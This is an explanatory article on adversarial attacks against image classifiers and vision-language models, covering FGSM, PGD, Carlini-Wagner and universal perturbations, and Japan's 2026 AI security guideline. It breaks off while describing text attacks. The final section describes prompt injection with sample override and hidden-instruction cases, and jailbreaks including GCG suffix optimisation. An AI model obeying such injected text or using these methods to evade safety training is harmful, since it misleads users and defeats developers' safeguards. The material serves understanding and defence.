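# Security threats to language models and vision-language models: what attacks on image classifiers teach about defending them

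## What are vision-language models, and why study attacks on image classifiers to protect them?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes pictures and text as input and responds with text or, when it controls a robot or a computer, with actions. It is built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. People use VLMs to describe photographs, extract numbers from scanned invoices and answer questions about charts. An image classifier has the narrower task of giving a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign".

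For more than a decade, researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel them. They have proposed many ways to create these images and to defend against them. VLMs are newer but also accept images, so the earlier results may apply to them too. How well they apply depends partly on how similar VLMs and classifiers are internally.

### One photograph in a classifier

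A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a road sign that closes a street to vehicles, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, which makes 150,528 numbers in all.

The classic tool for labelling such a picture is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its first layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of learned weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. The network lays a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. It then slides the filter along and repeats this. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives large sums at vertical edges and sums near zero on a plain wall.

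After each such layer, the network sets negative results to zero. After some layers it also shrinks the grids, for example by keeping only the largest value in each block of four. Filters in the next layer slide over these grids instead of the pixels, so they respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and arcs. Deeper layers respond to a red ring, and eventually to the whole sign.

The last layer computes one weighted sum of the remaining feature values for each label. These sums are the class scores. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the correct label, "no vehicles", scores 9, "speed limit 100" scores 4 and everything else scores far lower. The correct label then gets a probability of about 99.3 percent. Even so, an attacker only has to close a gap of five points,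 and can change any of the 150,528 numbers in the image to do it.

Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, so anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient, which is how much a score would change if one pixel changed slightly. An attacker can use gradients to adjust the pixels, just as training uses them to adjust the weights.

### The same photograph in a VLM

A VLM first uses a vision encoder to turn an image into vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model can use. Many VLMs take their encoder from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021, or from SigLIP, a later variant.

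CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, and both put out vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the internet with their captions. In each training step the two networks process a batch of *N* images and their *N* captions, and the training program computes the dot product of every image vector with every caption vector, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. Training pushes up the *N* products that belong to true pairs and pushes down the rest. For image *i*, with vector *v*ᵢ and captions *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the quantity to minimise is

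−log( exp(*v*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ / *T*) )

where *T* is a learned number that sets how sharply differences count. A matching term does the same from the side of each caption. SigLIP replaces this with a separate yes-or-no judgement on every combination of image and caption.

The fraction in the formula is the same softmax the classifier uses, with the captions in the batch in place of labels. CLIP can also classify images without further training. We encode "a photo of a no-vehicles sign", "a photo of a speed limit sign" and so on, then pick the text whose vector has the highest dot product with the image's. In this respect, a VLM's encoder is very similar to an ordinary classifier.

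They differ in architecture, though. OpenAI trained both CNNs and transformers as image encoders for CLIP, and the best performer was a transformer. VLM encoders today are usually transformers as well. A common version cuts the road-sign photograph into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each into a vector. From the first layer on, a mechanism called attention lets every square's vector draw on all the others, whereas a filter in an early CNN layer covers only a few neighbouring pixels. An attack that relies on a quirk of convolution may therefore fail on a transformer, but one that needs only gradients can still work, because transformers have gradients too.

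VLM developers usually keep CLIP's image encoder and discard its text encoder. A small network, the projector, converts the vector for each square of the image into one of the same length as the language model's token vectors. The language model then receives the converted vectors in one sequence with the vectors for the user's question, such as "May I drive down this street?", and writes its answer token by token. Designs vary. Flamingo, a VLM that Google DeepMind built in 2022, used a CNN as its image encoder. Both the encoder and the language model were frozen, and only the parameters connecting them were trained. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly do not publish their designs, so this account is based on open ones.

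Images give an attacker finer control over the language model's input than text does. Text reaches the model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker who works through text has to choose among them. Image vectors need not match any word, and an attacker can shift them by tiny amounts in any direction the encoder and the projector allow.

### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can put a sticker on a street sign before anyone photographs it, or alter the image file instead. Both attacks are possible against classifiers and VLMs. An attacker can also tamper with the training data or the weights before the model is used, and a VLM gives more opportunity for this because its encoder often comes from someone else. Finally, an attacker can collect many of the model's answers and use them to copy the model or learn about its training data.

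Attackers can also target a VLM through language. A CNN trained on road signs doesn't interpret a sentence on a card beneath the sign, but a VLM may treat that sentence as information or even follow it as an instruction. Attacks can also come through the user's question or any document the system fetches to answer it.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys 88 works on attacks, vulnerabilities and defences for models that combine text with images, sound or video. It divides the pipeline into encoding, fusion (where the model combines the vectors from different inputs) and output, and identifies weak points in each. Of the 65 works whose experiments it tabulates, 58 involve images or video. This count covers only peer-reviewed publications, so it reflects what researchers chose to study rather than what attackers do.

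Jain and colleagues argue that image encoders inherit weaknesses from their training on large image collections, which happens before a language model is attached, so images made to fool ordinary classifiers can also fool a VLM's encoder. The works they cite in that passage, from 2014 and 2018, show how to make such inputs for image and sound classifiers, but not that the inputs also work on VLMs. Their survey later describes better evidence from a 2023 experiment, in which researchers prepared images on openly available vision encoders and got Google's Bard to describe them wrongly. However, going from a vision encoder to a VLM is a smaller step than going from a CNN classifier to a VLM.

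### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

Figures on attacks mean little without three facts about the test.

Attacks differ first in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, and can either send many queries and watch how the answers change or prepare the picture on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target. If the picture then works on the target too, researchers call this transfer. With VLMs, it is also common for the attacker to know one component but not the rest, which Jain and colleagues call grey-box access. For example, CLIP's weights are free to download, so anyone attacking a product that uses a CLIP encoder has white-box access to the part that processes the picture, even if the language model behind it is secret. Of the 65 tabulated works, 36 assume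 black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mix them. White-box tests measure the worst case, so a high success rate in them does not by itself show that a closed product is at risk.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. The most common rule limits how much each colour value can change. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3 percent of the range, which a person will often miss. Other rules limit how many values can change but not by how much, which suits stickers better than faint noise.

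Last comes the goal. Write *x* for the photograph, δ for the change, *F* for the model and *L* for a loss, a measure of how far the model's output lies from a given answer. In the notation of Jain and colleagues, slightly simplified:

- Untargeted: choose δ to maximise *L*(*F*(*x* + δ), correct answer), with δ inside the budget. Anything except "no vehicles" counts as a success.
- Targeted: choose δ to minimise *L*(*F*(*x* + δ), the attacker's answer), again inside the budget. Only "speed limit 100" counts.

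An attacker can make a classifier output only a single label, but can make a VLM output a whole sentence or a command to another program. The survey adds jailbreaking as a goal, which has no counterpart in attacks on a road-sign classifier. In a jailbreak, the attacker maximises the chance that the output contains material the model was trained to refuse for safety reasons, and this can succeed even if the model perceives its input correctly.

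### The Japanese guideline

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) links classifiers and VLMs in its official "Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI", published on 27 March 2026. According to the ministry's English notice, *Results of the public comment solicitation on the Guidelines on Technical Measures* (2026), an AI Security Subcommittee began work in September 2025, and the ministry drafted the guidelines from its findings and received 52 public comments between 26 December and 29 January. Fourteen came from organisations, including Amazon Web Services Japan, Cisco, Fujitsu and Toshiba (総務省, 2026).

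*AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), a guideline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), is available only in Japanese. Its main text is for companies that develop AI or provide it to others, and mainly covers LLMs and systems that contain them. Most of it deals with prompt injection, crafted input that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions, and with denial of service, because an attacker can carry out either one simply by entering a prompt. The ministry leaves out AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, because the technology is changing too fast to settle on a stable list of threats and measures. It also expects that threats to VLMs and agents may differ in kind from those it covers, or be more serious.

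The second chapter of 総務省's *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026) has three pages on attacks against CNN image classifiers. The ministry includes them because many vision-language models (VLMs) are now appearing, and attackers can in some cases reuse methods from CNNs against them. It warns in a footnote that countermeasures for CNNs will not necessarily work for VLMs. The subcommittee, AI セキュリティ分科会 (2025), gave the same reason and the same warning in its December report.

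The chapter sorts the attacks by what the attacker has to do.

| Group | Attack on the classifier | Measures the ministry lists |
|---|---|---|
| Through a single input | Adversarial example: faint noise overwrites one object's features with another's | Train on adversarial examples; compare the outputs for the picture and for a copy with fewer colour levels |
| | Denial of service: a picture that is very costly to process | Filter by processing time; design for the worst case |
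| Through tampered data or models | Poisoned training data | Check that the data are trustworthy |
| | A doctored model offered to others | Check that the model is trustworthy |
| Through analysis of inputs and outputs | Extraction: copying the model | Round the confidence scores; limit the rate of queries |
| | Membership inference: finding out which pictures were in the training data | Round the scores; reduce overfitting |
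| | Inversion: reconstructing training pictures | Round the scores; restrict access to internal values |

The grouping is useful but gives little indication of how hard each attack is. At a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2025, Hidano, a member from KDDI Research, asked why the draft treated denial of service as a lesser threat for classifiers than for LLMs. A ministry official answered that an attacker needs only a prompt against an LLM, but has to know how the network processes images to attack a classifier (minutes, AI セキュリティ分科会, 2025). Even so, the published appendix puts denial of service in the first group, with adversarial examples.

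The minutes also show where the list of defences came from. *画像識別AI（CNN）に対する脅威と対策* (2025), the slides that the security company 三井物産セキュアディレクション prepared for that meeting, proposed two defences against adversarial examples: training on them and a technique called defensive distillation. Hidano replied that researchers had analysed distillation early on and had not kept it among the main defences. He also asked about three topics missing from the presentation: the colour-level comparison, poisoning, and certified robustness, which is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a given budget alters the answer. The ministry dropped distillation and added the colour-level comparison, but left certified robustness out of the final text. The table is therefore a practical selection by people who disagreed on some of it, not a ranking.

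The chapter contains very little about what carries over from image classifiers to VLMs. For the third group, the ministry notes that others have reported that the methods may be reusable against VLMs, but it cites no study. For the first two groups, it makes only the general remark about "some cases". Even the road sign in the appendix, which changes from "no vehicles" to "speed limit 100" under a layer of noise, is an illustration that the security company modelled on one in a 2014 research paper, not a test result.

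The warning that classifier defences may not work on VLMs is still plausible. One defence compares a classifier's output for an image with its output for a copy in fewer colours, which works because two lists of class scores are easy to compare. But a VLM may word its two answers differently even without an attack. Reducing the colours may remove faint noise, but it leaves printed text legible. Another defence rounds the confidence scores, but many chat products give out only text.

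Which attacks on image classifiers carry over to VLMs is therefore a separate question from which defences do. An attack carries over in the strong sense if the same image that fooled a CNN also fools a VLM, and in a weaker sense if the method works again once the attacker recomputes the image for the VLM. Even the weaker sense is enough to put a VLM at risk.

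## How are images altered to fool a convolutional classifier?

An attacker with white-box access to a classifier can alter an image in several ways to make the classifier mislabel it. These methods differ in how they search for the change, and in whether they look for the most damaging change within a size limit or the smallest change that causes an error.

### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the picture closest to a given photograph *x* that a network would give a label *t* of the attacker's choosing. Written out, the task is to

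minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that *F*(*x* + δ) = *t*

with every value of *x* + δ still a valid colour value. Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change: square the change to each value, add up the squares and take the root. Gradients are no use for this version of the problem, because the label stays the same under almost every tiny change and then jumps. The loss changes smoothly, so Szegedy and colleagues used it in place of the label:

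minimise *c*·‖δ‖₂ + *L*(*F*(*x* + δ), *t*)

The constant *c* sets how heavily changes to the picture are penalised. If it is too high, the picture barely changes and keeps its label, and if it is too low, the change is bigger than it needs to be. They tried different values of *c* and solved each version with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method.

One of their targets was AlexNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet labelled every altered picture they printed as "ostrich". The average change across 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 steps out of 255.

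Most of the measurements used small networks without convolutions and MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel grey images of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average change of 0.058 cut accuracy on the training images from 100 percent to zero. Random noise of strength 0.1, nearly twice as much, caused no errors.

They also split the 60,000 training images into halves, trained one network on each half, and altered test images to fool the first network. The second network got 5.9 percent of these wrong, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the changes up to 0.1, it got 43 percent wrong, compared with 2.7 percent for noise. The networks shared no training images, so the weakness could not be just an accident of one training run.

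### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS is slow because it solves a new optimisation problem for every picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives a much faster method by working out how an attacker would fool a purely linear model.

A linear score is a weighted sum of *n* input values, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. Changing the inputs by δ changes the score by *w*₁δ₁ + … + *w*ₙδₙ. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every term then raises the score, by ε·*m*·*n* in total, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights.

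A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose these are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and every weight has a size of 0.001. If each value changes by the full budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, which is about 4.7. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the terms cancel, and the total typically grows with the square root of the number of values, here 388. The score then moves by only about 0.012. The first change has almost 400 times the effect of the second, although both alter every value by the same amount.

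In the road-sign example, "no vehicles" led "speed limit 100" by five points. If the linear score represents that lead, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reduce it to 0.3, and one with a budget of 9/255 can reverse it.

A CNN is not linear, since it sets negative results to zero between layers. Over a short enough distance, though, a straight line is a good approximation to it:

*L*(*x* + δ) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *g*₁δ₁ + … + *g*ₙδₙ

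where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. This has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient where the weights were, so the same choice of signs is best. With *y* for the correct label, the altered picture is

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*F*(*x*), *y*))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Suppose the gradients for three colour values are 0.4, −0.002 and 0.03. With a budget of 8 steps per value, FGSM changes the colour values by +8, −8 and +8. It ignores the size of each gradient because leaving one value unchanged wouldn't allow a larger change to another. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a version that aims for a particular wrong label, in which the attacker computes the loss for that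 label and subtracts the resulting changes instead of adding them.

On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9 percent. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 percent of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its answers. This ε is a large change, about 64 steps out of 255, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or paper. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15 percent with ε = 0.1 on preprocessed pixel values.

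In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence and an altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3 percent. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints these figures. The budget was 0.007, which was a single step out of 255 on GoogLeNet's input scale. Budgets from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing their scales.

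### Many small steps

FGSM uses the gradient at the original picture for the entire move. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM caused an error rate of about 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. Making the budget sixteen times larger helped the attacker very little, as one would expect if the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide further away from it.

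The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues had already done this when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test under the name of projected gradient descent (PGD). It goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
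2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the result. If a value is now more than ε from the original, put it back at the edge of the budget, and keep every value between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with Π for the clipping:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*F*(*x*ₖ), *y*)) )

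Say a colour value was originally 100 and the budget is 8, so it must stay between 92 and 108. The random start puts it at 103. With steps of 2, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the clipping cuts back to 108. If the gradient for that value has changed sign by then, the next step takes it down to 106. FGSM has no way to change course like this. (The method climbs the loss, despite its name. "Descent" refers to the negative of the loss.)

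Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and 7 steps of size 2, or 20 steps for their hardest test. On MNIST they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. Even FGSM cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 percent at that budget, so the attacks are easier to compare on a more robust network. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples scored 87.3 percent on unaltered pictures, 56.1 percent under FGSM, 50.0 percent under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 percent under 20 steps.

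A search like this might still miss a much worse picture elsewhere in the budget. To check, Mądry and colleagues took five pictures from each dataset and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at pictures that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated worse pictures could exist where such a search rarely goes, so PGD is a strong test of a network, but passing it doesn't prove the network is safe.

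### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to fixing the result and looking for the smallest change, as Szegedy and colleagues had done, but with a better objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + *c*·*f*(*x* + δ)

*f*(*x*′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ *Z*ᵢ(*x*′) − *Z*ₜ(*x*′), −κ )

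*Z*ᵢ is the score for label *i* before the softmax, and *t* is the attacker's target label. The function *f* measures how far the target's score is below the highest score among the other labels. For the road sign, with scores of 9 and 4, *f* starts at 5. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal. If κ is zero, *f* can't fall any further, and the attacker then gains only by making the change smaller. With κ = 3, the search continues until the target leads by three points. Attackers set κ above zero when they plan to try the picture on another model.

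Using scores instead of probabilities mattered a great deal. When a network is very confident, the softmax is almost flat, so a small change to the picture barely changes the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of a more common loss, computed from the probabilities. It averaged about one millionth at the original picture and one half at the nearest adversarial example. No single value of *c* can balance the two terms across that range. Of the seven objectives they compared, the best found adversarial examples with changes about a third as large as the worst.

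Carlini and Wagner keep colour values valid by writing each one as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over *w*. They find *c* by binary search. They also made versions of the attack that limit the largest change to any value, or the number of pixels changed.

The table gives their results for the version that limits the largest change to any pixel value, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. They ran each attack on 1,000 pictures per dataset and searched for the smallest limit that worked. The sizes are averages over successful attempts, converted here to steps out of 255.

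| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% succeed, 66 steps | 51%, 7.4 steps | 2%, 16 steps |
| Repeated FGSM with clipping | 100%, 48 steps | 100%, 3.6 steps | 99%, 2.6 steps |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 41 steps | 100%, 3.3 steps | 100%, 1.5 steps |

Attacks that take many steps do much better than those that take one. Carlini and Wagner's method is only a little better than repeated FGSM here and about ten times slower, though no attack took more than a few minutes per picture. They write that on ImageNet they could reach any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its value by one level. But the changes they needed averaged 1.5 levels for a random label and about 2.5 for the least likely one, which suggests that this works only for some pictures and labels.

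Carlini and Wagner's attack also defeated defensive distillation, the technique that Japan's ministry later dropped from its list. Distillation trains a second network on the first one's softened probabilities, and its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner found that it had made the class scores about a hundred times larger. The softmax outputs then rounded to exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient to zero, so attacks that needed this gradient could not make progress. Their attack used the scores directly and succeeded every time.

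### One change for every picture

All of these attacks compute a separate change for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single change *v* could fool a network on most pictures. They required that *v* stay within a size limit and that the network label *x* + *v* differently from *x* for at least a chosen share of natural images *x*.

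The algorithm starts with *v* = 0 and goes through a collection of pictures. If adding the current *v* to a picture already changes its label, the algorithm moves on to the next picture. If not, it finds the smallest extra change to *v* that would change the label, adds it to *v*, and brings *v* back within the budget. It repeats this process over the whole collection until *v* fools enough of the pictures.

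"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training pictures to compute a universal change for each of six CNNs, limited to 10 steps out of 255 for each pixel value. Adding the change to 50,000 new pictures altered the network's label for between 77.8 percent (VGG-19) and 93.7 percent (VGG-F) of them. These figures include pictures the network had mislabelled to begin with, so they are not quite error rates. For GoogLeNet, a change computed from only 500 pictures fooled the network on more than 30 percent of new ones, even though 500 pictures can cover at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

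The changes also worked across networks. The change made for VGG-19 altered at least 53 percent of labels on each of the other five CNNs, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39 percent. An attacker who has a universal change can add the same faint pattern to each new picture without computing a gradient.

To find out why a single change can fool a classifier on many pictures, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest way across the boundary for many separate pictures. Most of these directions lay close to a small subspace, and a random change drawn from its 100 main directions fooled the classifier on nearly 38 percent of new pictures. If the directions were unrelated, the best universal change would be about as weak as random noise, which fooled only 10 percent of pictures at a size where their universal change fooled 85 percent. This explains universal changes by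 the shape of the boundaries, but doesn't explain why training produces that shape.

### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They thought these pockets were so rare that a test set almost never contains an adversarial example, but so densely scattered that there is one near every picture. They compared this to how the rational numbers are spread among the reals, and said they did not understand how often adversarial examples occur.

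Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the direction in which a picture is changed is what matters. If adversarial examples were isolated points produced by a very irregular function, they objected, two separately trained networks should not share them, yet they often do. As they moved a picture further along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed almost linearly and the wrong label held over a wide range. Carlini and Wagner later found a similar pattern on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target class's score rose almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

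On this account, networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and many small contributions add up as they did in the worked example. Adversarial examples would transfer between networks if the networks all learn something close to the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by running adversarial examples made for a maxout network on two simpler models. When the maxout network and a plain softmax classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. The figure was 54.3 percent for an RBF network, which responds strongly only near particular points and is far from linear. The researchers concluded that linearity was a major cause of transfer but not the only one.

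Linearity only partly explains the later attacks. On ImageNet, FGSM could make a network abandon its original label by changing pixel values by one level out of 255, but it reached a randomly chosen label only 2 percent of the time. Moving in a straight line from the original picture is evidently enough to change the label, but not to reach a chosen one reliably. Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial examples that lay against the direction of the original gradient. Linearity also explains little about what the weights are responding to.

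*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if *y*·*f*(*x*) stays positive on average after an attacker makes the worst change to each picture that the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. People don't notice such features, but training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't keep it from using them.

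Two made-up measurements show how this can happen. Measurement A averages 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Measurement B averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a spread of 0.05. B is much fainter but more reliable, because the classes overlap less. If the spreads are normally distributed, the best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its squared spread, which gives a score of A + 40B. A typical member of the first class scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering both measurements by 0.2 changes the score to 0.8 − 4 = −3.2, which is the wrong class. Relying on B is not a mistake, but a change of 0.2 is enough to move B from the first class's average to the second's. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for normally distributed data. The classifier in the example is also linear, so the two explanations are compatible. Linearity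 explains how small changes add up, and the reliability of faint measurements explains why training gives weight to the directions in which they do.

In their main experiment, they picked a wrong label for each training picture and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave that label. They then stored the altered picture under the wrong label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog marked "cat", for example. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

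| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong labels picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The 43.7 percent in the last row is the most striking result, because if every dog in the training set is marked "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will get them wrong in the test. The network that scored 43.7 percent must have learned from the faint alterations instead, so they must contain patterns that real cats also have.

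In a companion experiment, researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to attack. Since only the data had changed, the linearity of networks alone can't easily explain why they are vulnerable.

Several researchers published replies in the journal *Distill* in 2019, and Ilyas and colleagues responded to some of their points. Gabriel Goh found that when the wrong labels are random, some robust information leaks into the altered pictures, and a network can get a little accuracy from it. This weakens the evidence in the middle row of the table more than in the last row, where robust features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful, which shows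 that some adversarial examples are quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable.

Some evidence also suggests that people may not be blind to these features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that several networks produced for the same picture, which cancelled much of the noise and revealed recognisable shapes, such as parts of a frog. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reply to Ilyas and colleagues, cites experiments in which people matched the machine's label on adversarial images more often than chance. Perhaps people would recognise some of the features if they were less faint.

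### What the explanations predict for other architectures

The linear explanation doesn't depend on convolution. Szegedy and colleagues fooled networks without convolutional layers, and Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a classifier with no hidden layers. The explanation depends on how close to linear the model's response is within the budget. A vision transformer starts with a linear step, multiplying each square of the picture by a matrix, but attention then multiplies quantities computed from the picture by one another, which is not linear. If the explanation is right, gradient attacks will work on a transformer as long as its scores still change almost linearly when pixel values change by a few steps out of 255, which researchers can measure. For one picture to fool both a CNN and a transformer, the two models would also have to respond to similar directions of change.

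The other explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes this explanation, describes it as a view of vulnerability purely in terms of data and features. If it is right, any architecture trained for accuracy on the same pictures should learn fragile patterns, unless its design makes them hard to learn. Adversarial examples made for one architecture should then fool others to varying degrees. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered pictures made with one CNN, ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those pictures, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network with that architecture.

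By the same reasoning, a transformer trained on ImageNet should share many weaknesses with a CNN trained on ImageNet. CLIP's encoder should also have non-robust features, but they may overlap less with a classifier's, because OpenAI trained it on different pictures and for a different task, matching pictures to captions. This suggests that an attack is more likely to work on CLIP if the attacker recomputes it for the encoder than if they reuse the original altered picture.

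These are predictions, because all the experiments behind the two explanations predate the vision transformer, which was introduced in 2020. If a transformer matched a CNN's accuracy on ordinary pictures and withstood recomputed attacks without special training, that would count against both explanations.

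## How are language models attacked through text?

Researchers adapted much of their method for fooling image classifiers to text, where an attacker has no pixels to adjust, with mixed results. Meanwhile, other people found that ordinary sentences were often enough to get what they wanted from a language model.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) calls a prompt injection direct if the attacker enters crafted text as a prompt, and indirect if the attacker plants it in material that the LLM reads, such as a web page or an email.

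Suppose a museum's chatbot has a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that limits it to questions about opening hours. A visitor types that the earlier rules no longer apply and asks for a poem about ducks. If the chatbot writes the poem, the direct injection has worked. The ministry's example of an indirect injection is a false news story with a hidden line that tells any fact-checking AI to conclude that the story is true. A reader who asks an LLM to check the page gets the wrong verdict without typing anything unusual.

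A jailbreak is an attack on a model's safety training. If a model trained not to swear does so when asked to play a foul-mouthed pirate, that is a very mild jailbreak. The ministry follows OWASP, a software security organisation, in treating jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, describing a jailbreak as the user working against the developer and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. The duck poem doesn't fit this division well, because the visitor is the user but no safety rule is at stake.

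### One stream of tokens

An LLM receives the system prompt, the user's question and any fetched documents as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. From the sequence *x*₁ … *x*ₙ the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

*p*(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁ … *x*ₙ)

A language model applies the same calculations to a sentence from a web page as to one from the developer, so text meant only as data can also act as instructions.

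Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully prevented this way. Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others, but this only makes the models less likely to follow the wrong one.

A language model reads all its input as a single stream of text, and attackers exploit this by making their text look like another part of the stream. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from a large public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful one was to write text that looks like the model's own reasoning.

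This cause only partly explains jailbreaks, since the user is entitled to give instructions. But a model refuses certain kinds of requests because it gives a high probability to words like "I can't help with that", and all the other tokens in the sequence affect that probability. The attacker looks for text that lowers it.

### Gradients over token choices

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that needs white-box access. The attacker leaves a forbidden request unchanged and adds a suffix, typically of 20 tokens, that doesn't have to make sense to a reader.

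A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so an attacker using GCG targets only an opening that agrees and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the request's subject. An LLM that begins this way tends to continue with the answer. Targeting "Sure" alone is risky because a suffix that changes the subject and asks for a joke could also produce it.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes the target phrase:

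*L* = −log *p*(target | request + suffix)

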